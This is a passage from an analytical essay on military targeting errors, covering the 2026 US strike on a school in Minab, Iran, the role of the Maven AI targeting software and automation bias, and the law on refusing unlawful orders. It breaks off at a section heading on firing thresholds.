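The army also seldom punished haste. By December 2024 it was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody had faced charges. According to TRT Haber's summary of the later +972 report, about 150 cases had been examined by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes. To save time, the army had also stopped checking whom a bomb had killed when the target was junior, according to Abraham's sources, so an officer who approved the wrong man would probably never find out.

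## The strike on the school in Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Some Israeli officers in Gaza had reportedly approved a man as a target after 20 seconds, but the school in Minab went through a review with several stages. The reviewers were confident throughout that it was a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, although it had not been one for about ten years. Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

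### Half an hour to empty a school

Airwars (2026) collected accounts from survivors and parents. The war began that morning while the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was in session, and staff ended lessons and asked parents by phone to collect their children. One mother said the school called at 11:08. Her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck, and he and their daughter died. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The second hit a prayer room where staff had taken some children for safety.

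Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor gave a total of 156 in April, after Iranian state media had reported 168.

Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike. In one teacher's class, parents had already picked up 14 of the 22 pupils. If the missiles had come an hour later, the building would probably have been almost empty and most of the children would have survived, though the attack would still have been a mistake.

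Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 8 March the investigative group Bellingcat published its analysis of a video that showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the Guards' compound next to the school. Bellingcat knew of no other country in the war that had Tomahawks. Three days later the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

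### A note in the wrong system

The fullest account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. In interviews, officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry described a series of small failures, several of which someone could have caught.

The first failure began years before the strike. The school building once stood inside a Guards' navy compound, which American intelligence had classified as a military site. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2017 the school had its own walls and entrances. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football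 pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian summary of Bloomberg's findings.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Guards facility. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, then used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency to create the coordinates for the strike.

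The officers may also have used outdated satellite imagery. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. Perhaps the image was older than that, or perhaps it did show the building and nobody recognised it as a school. In the first case the officers needed a newer image, and in the second they needed more time or a colleague who was better at reading the one they had.

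The military had about seven years to move one analyst's note from one system to another, so haste does not explain the outdated entry. At most, a slower campaign might have given someone a better chance of noticing the mistake before the missile strike.

### What staff expected of Maven

Planners entered the site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. Maven, AI targeting software made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose targets and coordinate operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff had previously used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand, according to Lyngaas's CNN article *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Lyngaas also reports that tools such as Anthropic's Claude searched the data during the Iran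 war and flagged potential targets for commanders.

This process led to the school being recommended as a target for the first day. It is unclear how much the software's ranking contributed to that. The Guards' navy was already high on Central Command's list, and the main database listed the school as one of the navy's facilities. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the public reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

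Maven seems to have contributed less directly. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, some people at Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why those people expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

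Palantir's denial is plausible but narrow. If Maven was never supposed to check the age of the intelligence, it did not malfunction when it passed on an old entry. But the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it, which suggests the earlier version did not do this, or did not do it well. Palantir also employs several former senior officers, and some of its staff work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. These employees were well placed to correct the misunderstanding if they knew about it, though there is no public evidence that they did.

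This is a slightly unusual form of automation bias. The Patriot crews in 2003 believed a false warning on their screens, while in the Minab strike some staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. An operator can question a symbol on a screen more easily than a warning that never appeared.

### Three questions before the strike

The American military calls the path from intelligence to attack the "kill chain". Analysts are first supposed to assess how reliable and recent the intelligence is. Planners then decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Lawyers examine whether the target is lawful, a senior commander approves the strike, and a launch crew fires the weapon.

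According to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja'*, before the final decision on Minab the reviewers asked whether the target was lawful, whether the intelligence was sufficient, and whether they had taken reasonable measures to reduce the danger to civilians. They answered yes to all three questions. The Pentagon's investigators later found that people all along the chain had been highly confident that the target was a Guards facility.

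That confidence was worth little if everyone got it from the same database entry. A lawyer who reads that a building belongs to the Guards' navy will probably conclude that it is a lawful target, and a planner estimating civilian harm will expect few civilians inside. Their approvals look independent, but neither of them has rechecked what the building is. The two Patriot batteries that reported a missile in April 2003 may have reinforced each other's error in much the same way.

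The reviewers could have found the mistake, but some of the evidence was easier to reach than the rest. A reviewer with only a few minutes was unlikely to find the analyst's note in the unconnected system. Searching for the site on a public map would have taken seconds, although people working on classified networks may not have had one available. A new satellite image taken on any school morning would probably have been the best check, and there were years in which to take one because the site was fixed.

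The launch crew had the least opportunity to intervene. Planners elsewhere usually prepare the coordinates for a Tomahawk, and the crew that launches it normally never sees the target. The two missiles hit less than a minute apart, so both were presumably in the air before anyone could have learned what the first had struck.

### Where the haste came from

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalise targets and created a sense of urgency. Work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts had to be done in days. Lists of proposed targets that had once taken staff hours to prepare took several minutes with Maven.

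Central Command had built its system for this pace. General Michael Kurilla, who led the command until 2025, said in April that it could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours "with the capacity to do even more", as Lyngaas reports. He recalled that the difficulty of collecting and analysing data had limited the number of strikes in Afghanistan. Software has since removed much of that limit. But someone still has to check whether each target matches its database entry, and making the target list easier to produce does not by itself speed up this check.

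A slower opening attack would have given Iran more time to disperse its forces and fire back. This is a reason to hit many targets at once, but it does not explain why planners had to finish checking them in a few days, since the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as responding to an attack without time to plan. Leaving one doubtful building off a list of 1,000 would also have weakened the campaign very little, and the United States could still have fired its missiles at the adjacent base.

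A UN fact-finding mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. A commander can leave, so planners could have had little time to decide whether to attack him. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg, however, described the site as a facility on a planned list. Both accounts may be true. But even if the planners had only minutes to act on the report about the commander, they could have established what the building was long before he supposedly arrived.

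### From ten people to one

In August 2021, the American military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. The Biden administration then expanded the Pentagon's efforts to prevent civilian harm. Its 2022 strategy called for more thorough planning before attacks, including maps of where civilians were. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports for the investigative newsroom ProPublica that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Allam's sources also said that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of permitted targets.

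Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. If each of 1,000 targets took half an hour to review, ten people would need 50 hours each, a little more than a working week, while one person would need 500 hours, or about three months.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, but reviews had become routine in recent years. The officials blamed staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so ten people might have made no difference if commanders had not consulted them. A review might also have missed the error. Reviewers normally map a target's civilian surroundings, and this map would have had to account for a playground, but they too might have started from the database. Current and former officials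 told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, but they were judging many operations, not this one.

### No known request for more time

No public evidence shows that an operator asked for more time to check the Minab target and was refused, that anyone in the chain objected to the strike, or that anyone approved it for fear of punishment. The officials described pressure on the whole process, and nobody has reported a threat against a particular person.

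The New Arab covered a report that the United States had ignored intelligence warnings before the strike. Such warnings could show that people had reason to check the target again, but they would not by themselves show that an operator about to approve it knew of them, or that a superior refused a request for more time.

Evidence of an objection may be missing because the Pentagon has kept it private. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that Pentagon investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. Those interviews might contain an objection. But the reported confidence along the chain suggests a simpler explanation, that the people who approved the strike saw no reason to question it. An officer who suspects that an image is old has to choose between checking and obeying. If nobody involved in the strike suspected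 anything, nobody faced that choice, and the hurry caused harm by leaving people too little time to become suspicious.

This makes Minab an uncertain example of a conflict between obeying orders and obeying the laws of war. The planners' orders to work fast did conflict with their duty to verify targets, but it is unknown whether any of them felt this.

### The UN mission and the American reply

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on 17 September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and, on the same day, at a sports complex in Lamerd, where 22 civilians died. US Central Command denies striking Lamerd. The report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity for killing protesters,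 which makes it harder to dismiss the panel as biased toward that government.

The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had failed in its duty under Article 57 and customary law to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact. That finding rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door, but it does not show that the planners knew the building was a school.

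The finding on verification is well supported. The building had been in the same place for years, a satellite could photograph it, and there was public evidence that it was a school. Checking the site again seems to have been practicable, even with the war days away.

The mission's view of the American state of mind is more contestable. It said that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that the United States had directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Recklessness, unlike carelessness, requires awareness of the risk. The confidence that the Pentagon's investigators found along the chain is evidence against that awareness, at least among the people who approved the strike. But experienced planners know that intelligence goes out of date, and if they could see how old this intelligence was, they may have understood the risk. The analyst who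 made the 2019 note knew that the site had changed, but nobody has shown that the note reached anyone who approved the target. The mission was judging the conduct of a state, and a court would need to know what a particular officer had seen before it could call that officer reckless.

A March article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the school was not a permissible target and that a wrong classification cannot justify an attack, however confidently people believe it. Gary Corn, a former legal counsel to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an investigation would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. These positions are compatible, because the article concerns the status of the building and Corn's comment concerns the conduct of the people who attacked it. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh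 Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) returned to the legal question in November, using the available evidence because the Pentagon's report was still not public.

The American government rejects the UN report. A White House spokeswoman said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither statement addressed the mission's point about verification. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. That is probably true, but it does not answer the charge of failing to check.

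### An unpublished investigation

By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not published its report, and there was no public sign that it had disciplined anyone. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said it was still under way. Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla at Central Command and ordered the inquiry, promised Congress transparency in May. The most he has acknowledged publicly is that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of a later Bloomberg story.

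Members of both parties have asked the Pentagon for more information. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March about the role of AI, including Maven, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly while the investigation continued. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, has accused the Pentagon of deliberately withholding the results. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, also wants the Pentagon to explain to Congress what went wrong.

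Iran's vice-president for legal affairs said in November that the country had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and cited Iranian state television, so the progress of these cases needs better confirmation.

Iranian officials have also accused two officers of an American destroyer, the USS *Spruance*, of ordering the launch. NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) reports that in November an Iranian embassy reposted their names with the words "We will find you". If the ship did fire the missiles, these officers had probably received the target from people ashore. Anonymous officials have described the failures of analysts, planners and political leaders without naming those responsible, so the threat has fallen on people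 who may have had little chance to discover the mistake.

### Tighter reviews at Central Command

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also receive more information from public sources, and staff must do more to review and refresh planned targets before commanders authorise a strike. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

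These changes address the actual error. A program that compared the database with public maps and recent images would probably have flagged the school, and it could check 1,000 targets without delaying the campaign by weeks. It would also give staff the warning that some had wrongly expected to receive.

But Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases. If nobody updates the entry after a warning, the same mistake can recur in the next plan. The new functions may also strengthen the habit that caused trouble before, because staff now have more reason to assume that Maven will flag outdated data and may check less carefully when it doesn't. Some civilian buildings have no website or painted playground for the software to detect. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence will lead to more deadly errors.

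### A doctrine for faster targeting

In April, a few weeks after announcing the Minab investigation, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, replacing the one from September 2024. The Joint Staff said the revision came from a process lasting several years, and it is unclear whether the document reflects any lessons from Iran. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, according to NDTV.

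The doctrine devotes a new chapter to the future of targeting. It predicts systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This forecast does not authorize anyone to field such a system. More cautious passages add material on reducing civilian harm, say that automation does not replace human thinking, and hold commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-supported decisions but does not provide any.

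The doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate a target by quickly comparing data from several platforms. At Minab this could have helped if the AI had connected the analyst's note to the main database, but not if every source had copied the same old classification.

Having operators monitor strikes instead of initiating them would matter most to an operator with a vague doubt. An uneasy reviewer at Minab could in principle have withheld approval until someone produced a newer image. If he had only a veto, he would have had to use it before the launch because of his doubt. The change would make little difference to a reviewer with no doubts.

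### Approval and control

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). In the spring, Hegseth had given senators the Pentagon's usual assurance about who decides: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A former CIA director likewise said in November that a human had made the decision at Minab, with help from AI in targeting.

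The Minab strike supports what the witnesses said. On the available evidence, Hegseth's description fits the strike, because people reviewed the target and a commander approved it. They still hit a school that anyone could have found on a public map. A click on an approval button shows that someone agreed to a strike, but not that they had the means and time to discover a mistake.

The case is weaker evidence that AI was to blame for the loss of control. People misclassified the building before the Pentagon relied heavily on Maven, and a slower staff working from the same database might have approved the same target. The Kabul strike of 2021 also followed a mistaken identification, although the staff there had no list of 1,000 targets to get through. But the software did let a small staff prepare a very large attack in days, when the people whose job was to look for civilians had mostly gone.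 *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. An answer about Minab would have to include how long each reviewer spent on the school and what was on the screen at the time, and the Pentagon has not disclosed either.

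## Refusing or delaying an order

An officer with doubts about the school in Minab could have refused to approve the strike, asked for time to check, or approved it and recorded the doubt. Military law protects an officer who refuses an obviously criminal order, but gives much less protection to one who only suspects that a target is wrong. An officer looking at a coordinate and a confidence score can seldom be sure.

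### The inference of lawfulness

American courts-martial start from the inference that orders are lawful. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a subordinate who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so at his or her peril. The British minister told Parliament much the same in 1954. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime".

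A court-martial cannot properly convict someone of disobeying an order that was in fact unlawful. But a soldier's sincere belief that an order is illegal does not make it illegal, and the accused may not find out whether it was until the trial. In 2001, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces considered the conviction of Michael New, a soldier who had received a bad-conduct discharge after refusing to wear United Nations insignia on his Army uniform. He argued that the members of the court-martial, who act as a jury, should have decided every element of the offence. The court treated the lawfulness of the order as a question of law for the judge.

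The Uniform Code of Military Justice does not make it a separate offence to obey an unlawful order. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the Code contains only a duty to obey lawful orders, although the military profession strongly expects its members to refuse unlawful ones. The legal pressure to refuse comes from the risk of being charged with an ordinary crime. A soldier who shoots a prisoner on command can face a murder charge, and the court must then decide whether the command excuses the killing.

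### When obedience is a defence

*Defending the Indefensible*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre, quotes Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Under Article 33, people who commit a crime on a superior's orders remain responsible unless three conditions all hold: they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

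National rules differ in how well they expect a subordinate to recognize an unlawful order. The table compares Article 33 with the American rule, Australia's current rule, and the German military code in force during the world wars.

| Rule | Subordinates who carried out an unlawful order have a defence if |
|---|---|
| United States, Rule 916(d) | they did not know that it was unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense would not have known |
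| Rome Statute, Article 33 | they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know that it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful |
| Australia, Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 | they did not know that it was unlawful, and nobody could reasonably expect them to have known |
| Germany, historical military code | they did not go beyond the order, and they did not know that it concerned a crime |

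The old German code gave subordinates a wider defence than the current American rule does, because the defence depended only on what the accused knew. American courts also consider whether an ordinary person would have recognised the order as unlawful. They did so in the case of Private Charles Keenan, a US Marine who killed a Vietnamese man on a superior's orders. The military's highest court held that such an order was no justification.

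The two approaches can lead to the same result, because a court may infer what the accused knew from how obvious the crime was. After the First World War, a German court in Leipzig tried two lieutenants who had helped to fire on lifeboats carrying survivors of the *Llandovery Castle*, a British hospital ship that their submarine had sunk. They argued that they had followed their commander's orders. The judges accepted that subordinates may normally assume that an order is legal, but held that the rule against firing on the lifeboats was simple and that everybody, including the accused, knew it.

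The same court acquitted Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had torpedoed another hospital ship, the *Dover Castle*. The German Admiralty had ordered such attacks because it believed the Allies were using hospital ships for military purposes. Neumann had seen the government's memoranda alleging this misuse, and the judges found that he believed the attacks were legitimate reprisals.

### A coordinate and a score

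An operator who approves a target from AI targeting support is usually closer to Neumann's position than to the two lieutenants'. The lieutenants could see that they were shooting at people in lifeboats. Neumann relied on information from his superiors that made an attack on a protected ship look lawful. A reviewer at Minab had even less reason for alarm than Neumann, because the reviewer's records described a naval facility, while Neumann knew that his target was a hospital ship.

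The test of manifest illegality works best when the order describes the crime, as an order to kill a prisoner does. An order to strike an enemy command post at a given location describes a lawful attack. If the attack turns out to be unlawful, the reason is usually an earlier mistake of fact, caused, for example, by an old satellite image or a phone that a militant has given to his brother. The operator sees only the result of that mistake on the screen.

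A high score makes refusal even harder to justify. Suppose a system gives each of 100 targets a score of 0.94, and the score is accurate, so 94 are valid and six are not. All 100 look the same to the officer. If he refuses them all, he will be right six times and will probably have disobeyed a lawful order 94 times. He will help to attack six invalid targets if he approves them all, without seeing an order that looks manifestly unlawful. The score may also be much too high if the data behind it is out of date.

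The Australian legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, asks when a soldier should disobey an order that depends on an autonomous system. He accepts that soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and comes from a superior acting within their professional competence. If an order is ambiguous, soldiers must seek clarification, and if they get none, they must follow the law of war. A soldier with good reason to believe an order is unlawful may have a duty to disobey it. Moral disagreement is not enough, because the soldier's objection must rest on a mistake of fact.

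On this view, soldiers need to be aware that an order could be unlawful and be willing to ask about it, which is more demanding than waiting for an order that is obviously criminal. How much a court should expect of them depends on their rank, their experience and whether there is an emergency. The officer with the old image, for example, has a factual reason to ask. If nobody answers, Walker-Munro's approach seems to favour holding fire until someone has taken the feasible precautions. A court-martial that starts from the inference of lawfulness might disagree.

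Walker-Munro also wants people to be able to validate a system's advice before a commander issues the order, for example with additional satellite or ground surveillance. This is sensible for a planned strike, because an officer who questions the data at the planning stage is not yet disobeying an order. It would not have helped the Patriot crew that had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. He also warns that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance. Operators may find this hard to act on, because past reliability is often the only evidence they have about the system.

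### Ninety seconds without a standard

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes what this is like for a commander. At 02:47 an allied country's AI model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours working out the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to advise.

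The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or to Australia's, then puts an improvised question to the allied intelligence staff. Both answers come in time. The strike goes ahead as planned, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months. The commander had to invent this procedure because none had been taught in training.

The article argues that Australia has not published a standard for commanders who act on an AI recommendation under such pressure. The general rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution still apply, as does the test of what a reasonable commander would do. But Australian doctrine does not yet explain how to apply them to a recommendation from a system that the commander did not build and cannot fully audit. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because no manual could fix in advance how much doubt is too much. Still,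 it is hard on officers that a court may later compare them with a reasonable commander when the army has not described what such a commander would ask.

### Refusing, asking for time and recording a doubt

The Cove article ends with a reminder to officers that they "can say no." Refusing is the riskiest course for the operator, and being right about the target may not be a complete defence. If the commander reasonably believed that a house was a command post, the order to strike it was arguably lawful when he gave it, even if a family was inside. A prosecutor might not want to charge an officer for refusing that order. But if the strike never takes place, nobody may ever learn who was in the house, so the officer may be unable to prove that refusing prevented a mistake.

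Asking for more time differs from refusing because the operator is still willing to carry out the order. A request such as "I can approve this when I have the newer image" gives the superior a reason for the delay and a chance to supply the missing information. Such a request is hard to call wilful disobedience unless the order required immediate action, and Walker-Munro treats asking for clarification as part of a soldier's duty. However, the request uses up some of the time available for the decision. If the superior replies that the strike must go ahead now, the operator must again choose between obeying and refusing.

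A unit can make such requests less personal by building them into its procedures. The Cove's article suggests requiring a second officer to approve some AI-recommended strikes, within a time limit the unit sets beforehand. An operator who waits for that approval is following orders, so he doesn't have to defend his own hesitation.

An operator can also record a doubt and go ahead. One of the article's suggestions is a flag for recommendations based on suspect data, for instance when the training data is of unknown origin or the developers have recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes the paperwork and can trigger a review afterwards. Such records could help a military discover that a model often makes the same error, but they do not protect the people at the first target.

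Recording a doubt may not protect the operator either. He could still plead superior orders, because a note that the image looked old does not prove he knew the order was unlawful. But the note is evidence that he noticed a problem and approved the strike before anyone had resolved it. If a check was feasible, the note would make it harder to argue that he had taken the precautions Article 57 requires. An operator who understands this may write nothing down, and the military would then lose the information the flag was meant to collect.

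Officers in the earlier cases seldom took any of these steps. The captain of the *Sides* kept his doubts to himself, and David, the Israeli reservist, refused further service rather than a particular strike. Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* held fire for a time, but as captain he did not need permission to wait.

### Training for obedience

Armies train soldiers to obey without thinking, because hesitation in combat can get people killed. *Defending the Indefensible* quotes a definition of drill as a way to "instil instinctive obedience and reaction to words of command". Australian recruits also learn that they may refuse illegal orders. The article argues that soldiers in battle will follow even a dubious order and question it later, unless it is overtly illegal. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, compares making soldiers draw fine legal distinctions in combat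 to making them sail between Scylla and Charybdis.

The law professor Martha Minow, in *Living Up to Rules* (2007), doubts that the threat of punishment can change this much. She reviews psychological research on obedience and conformity, and concludes that ordinary soldiers are badly placed to follow a rule to obey every order except illegal ones. She would still keep the superior-orders defence narrow, to uphold the ideal that individuals are responsible for what they do. To prevent atrocities, she mainly recommends changes to the organisation around the soldier, such as better training, commanders who visibly care about the law, and legal advice at every level.

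Minow opens with a case in which a threat worked. In 1945 the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg warned an SS general that he would see him hanged as a war criminal if the general carried out an order to massacre the Jews of the Budapest ghetto. The general, who knew exactly what the order was, backed down, and more than 60,000 people survived. A similar threat would have much less effect on an officer who believes he is approving an attack on a naval base, because he would not think it applied to him.

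Minow also observes that serious abuses today come less often from explicit orders than from lax supervision, tacit encouragement, stress and pressure to produce results. The Israeli officers' accounts of Gaza fit this description well, since nobody had to order an officer to attack a civilian. Without an unlawful order to refuse, an officer can only work more slowly or ask for more evidence, and the law on manifestly unlawful orders offers little guidance about either.

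### The American dispute over illegal orders

Since 2025, American politicians and officials have been arguing over who may tell soldiers to refuse orders. The dispute began with the deployment of National Guard troops to American cities and a campaign of lethal strikes on boats that the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. It was not about autonomous systems, but it matters to their operators because the government's treatment of people who talk about refusal may affect how safe a serving officer feels raising doubts about an order.

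On 18 November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to members of the military and the intelligence services. "Our laws are clear," Kelly said. "You can refuse illegal orders." The video gave no examples of illegal orders. Six days later the Defense Department announced a review and said it might recall Kelly to active duty for a court-martial as a result.

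Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026, began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pension, and warned of possible criminal prosecution if he continued. Federal prosecutors also sought charges against Kelly and other lawmakers over the video, but a grand jury in Washington refused to approve them (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*, CNN). Two days later, on 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked Hegseth's measures.

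Leon gave his reasons in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The government relied on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam. The Court held that the "fundamental necessity for obedience" can justify limits on speech within the military that would be unconstitutional outside it. Leon found that no court had extended this reasoning to retired service members. He added that it had even less force against a senator, whose job includes overseeing the military.

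The government appealed. Hegseth responded to the ruling on social media by writing "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain,'" according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). At a hearing on 7 May, two of the three appeal judges seemed unwilling to treat Kelly like the Army doctor, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). Judge Nina Pillard pointed out that the Naval Academy teaches the duty to refuse illegal orders. Judge Florence Pan indicated that the court might uphold Leon's ruling without deciding what standard applies to retired officers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. The injunction was still in force in mid-September, with the appeal pending, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over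 Military Speech* (2026).

### The argument from discipline

The administration's lawyers argued that retired officers remain part of the armed forces, can return to active duty and can influence serving troops, as The Spokesman-Review's *US appeals court weighs Pentagon bid to punish Senator Mark Kelly* reports. They also asked the judges to consider Kelly's conduct as a whole rather than a single sentence in a video. Hegseth's letter accused him of repeatedly calling lawful operations illegal and advising troops to refuse related orders. In Hegseth's view, this undermined the chain of command and created confusion about duty.

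The worry about confusion is partly justified. Because the lawmakers named no particular order, a young soldier who took their advice would have had to decide alone which orders were illegal. If a judge later disagreed, the soldier would be punished, not the lawmakers. An air-defence crew also cannot debate the legality of each engagement while a missile is approaching. These are good reasons to teach the rule carefully, with examples and its limits, but weaker reasons to punish someone for repeating it, since the government teaches it to future officers.

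According to press reports cited in Leon's opinion, American forces carried out a second strike on 2 September 2025 to kill survivors clinging to the wreckage of a boat. Kelly said on CNN that such a strike seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused the order. If the reports are right, the case resembles the *Llandovery Castle* much more than the *Dover Castle*. Anyone who knew that the targets were shipwrecked survivors had the main fact needed to judge the order, without having to trace an error through a database. In his letter, Hegseth said that the operations Kelly had criticised were lawful.

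### Serving officers and the cost of speaking up

Leon's ruling gives little protection to an operator on active duty. He accepted that serving members have no constitutional protection for speech that undermines the chain of command, and he cited a case in which a court upheld the discipline of a reserve officer who had urged squadron members to disregard orders. Telling a superior that an image looks old is quite different, and none of the speech cases Leon discussed concerned a private warning about a target. But an operator who is unsure which speech can be punished may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

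Some evidence suggests that the dispute has made people more cautious. Forty-one retired officers told the court that many veterans were declining to take part in public debate because they feared official reprisal. This is only indirect evidence about officers in a targeting cell. In October 2026, *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argued that military leaders must be able to raise legal concerns and challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. It warns about the climate in the armed forces but does not measure how many officers have stayed silent.

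Operators may fear prosecution for delay more than the risk warrants. In the cases from the *Stark* to Minab, no operator is known to have been prosecuted for taking too long over a machine's recommendation. The *Stark* reprimands concerned the ship's readiness, and the longest prison sentence went to the commander near Tehran, who had fired without permission. These are only a few prominent incidents, so a court-martial elsewhere may have tried someone for such a delay. A superior can also punish hesitation informally, with a poor report or a transfer, and the public might never hear of it.

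## How time limits, penalties and machine advice change the decision to fire

Fear of blame for delay can change an operator's decision even when the evidence about the target stays the same. A simple model shows how, and experiments with soldiers, cadets and civilians have tested parts of the model. Military participants often resisted a machine's advice, while people who had little other evidence tended to follow it, even when it was random. None of the experiments varied the penalty for delay.

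### A threshold for firing

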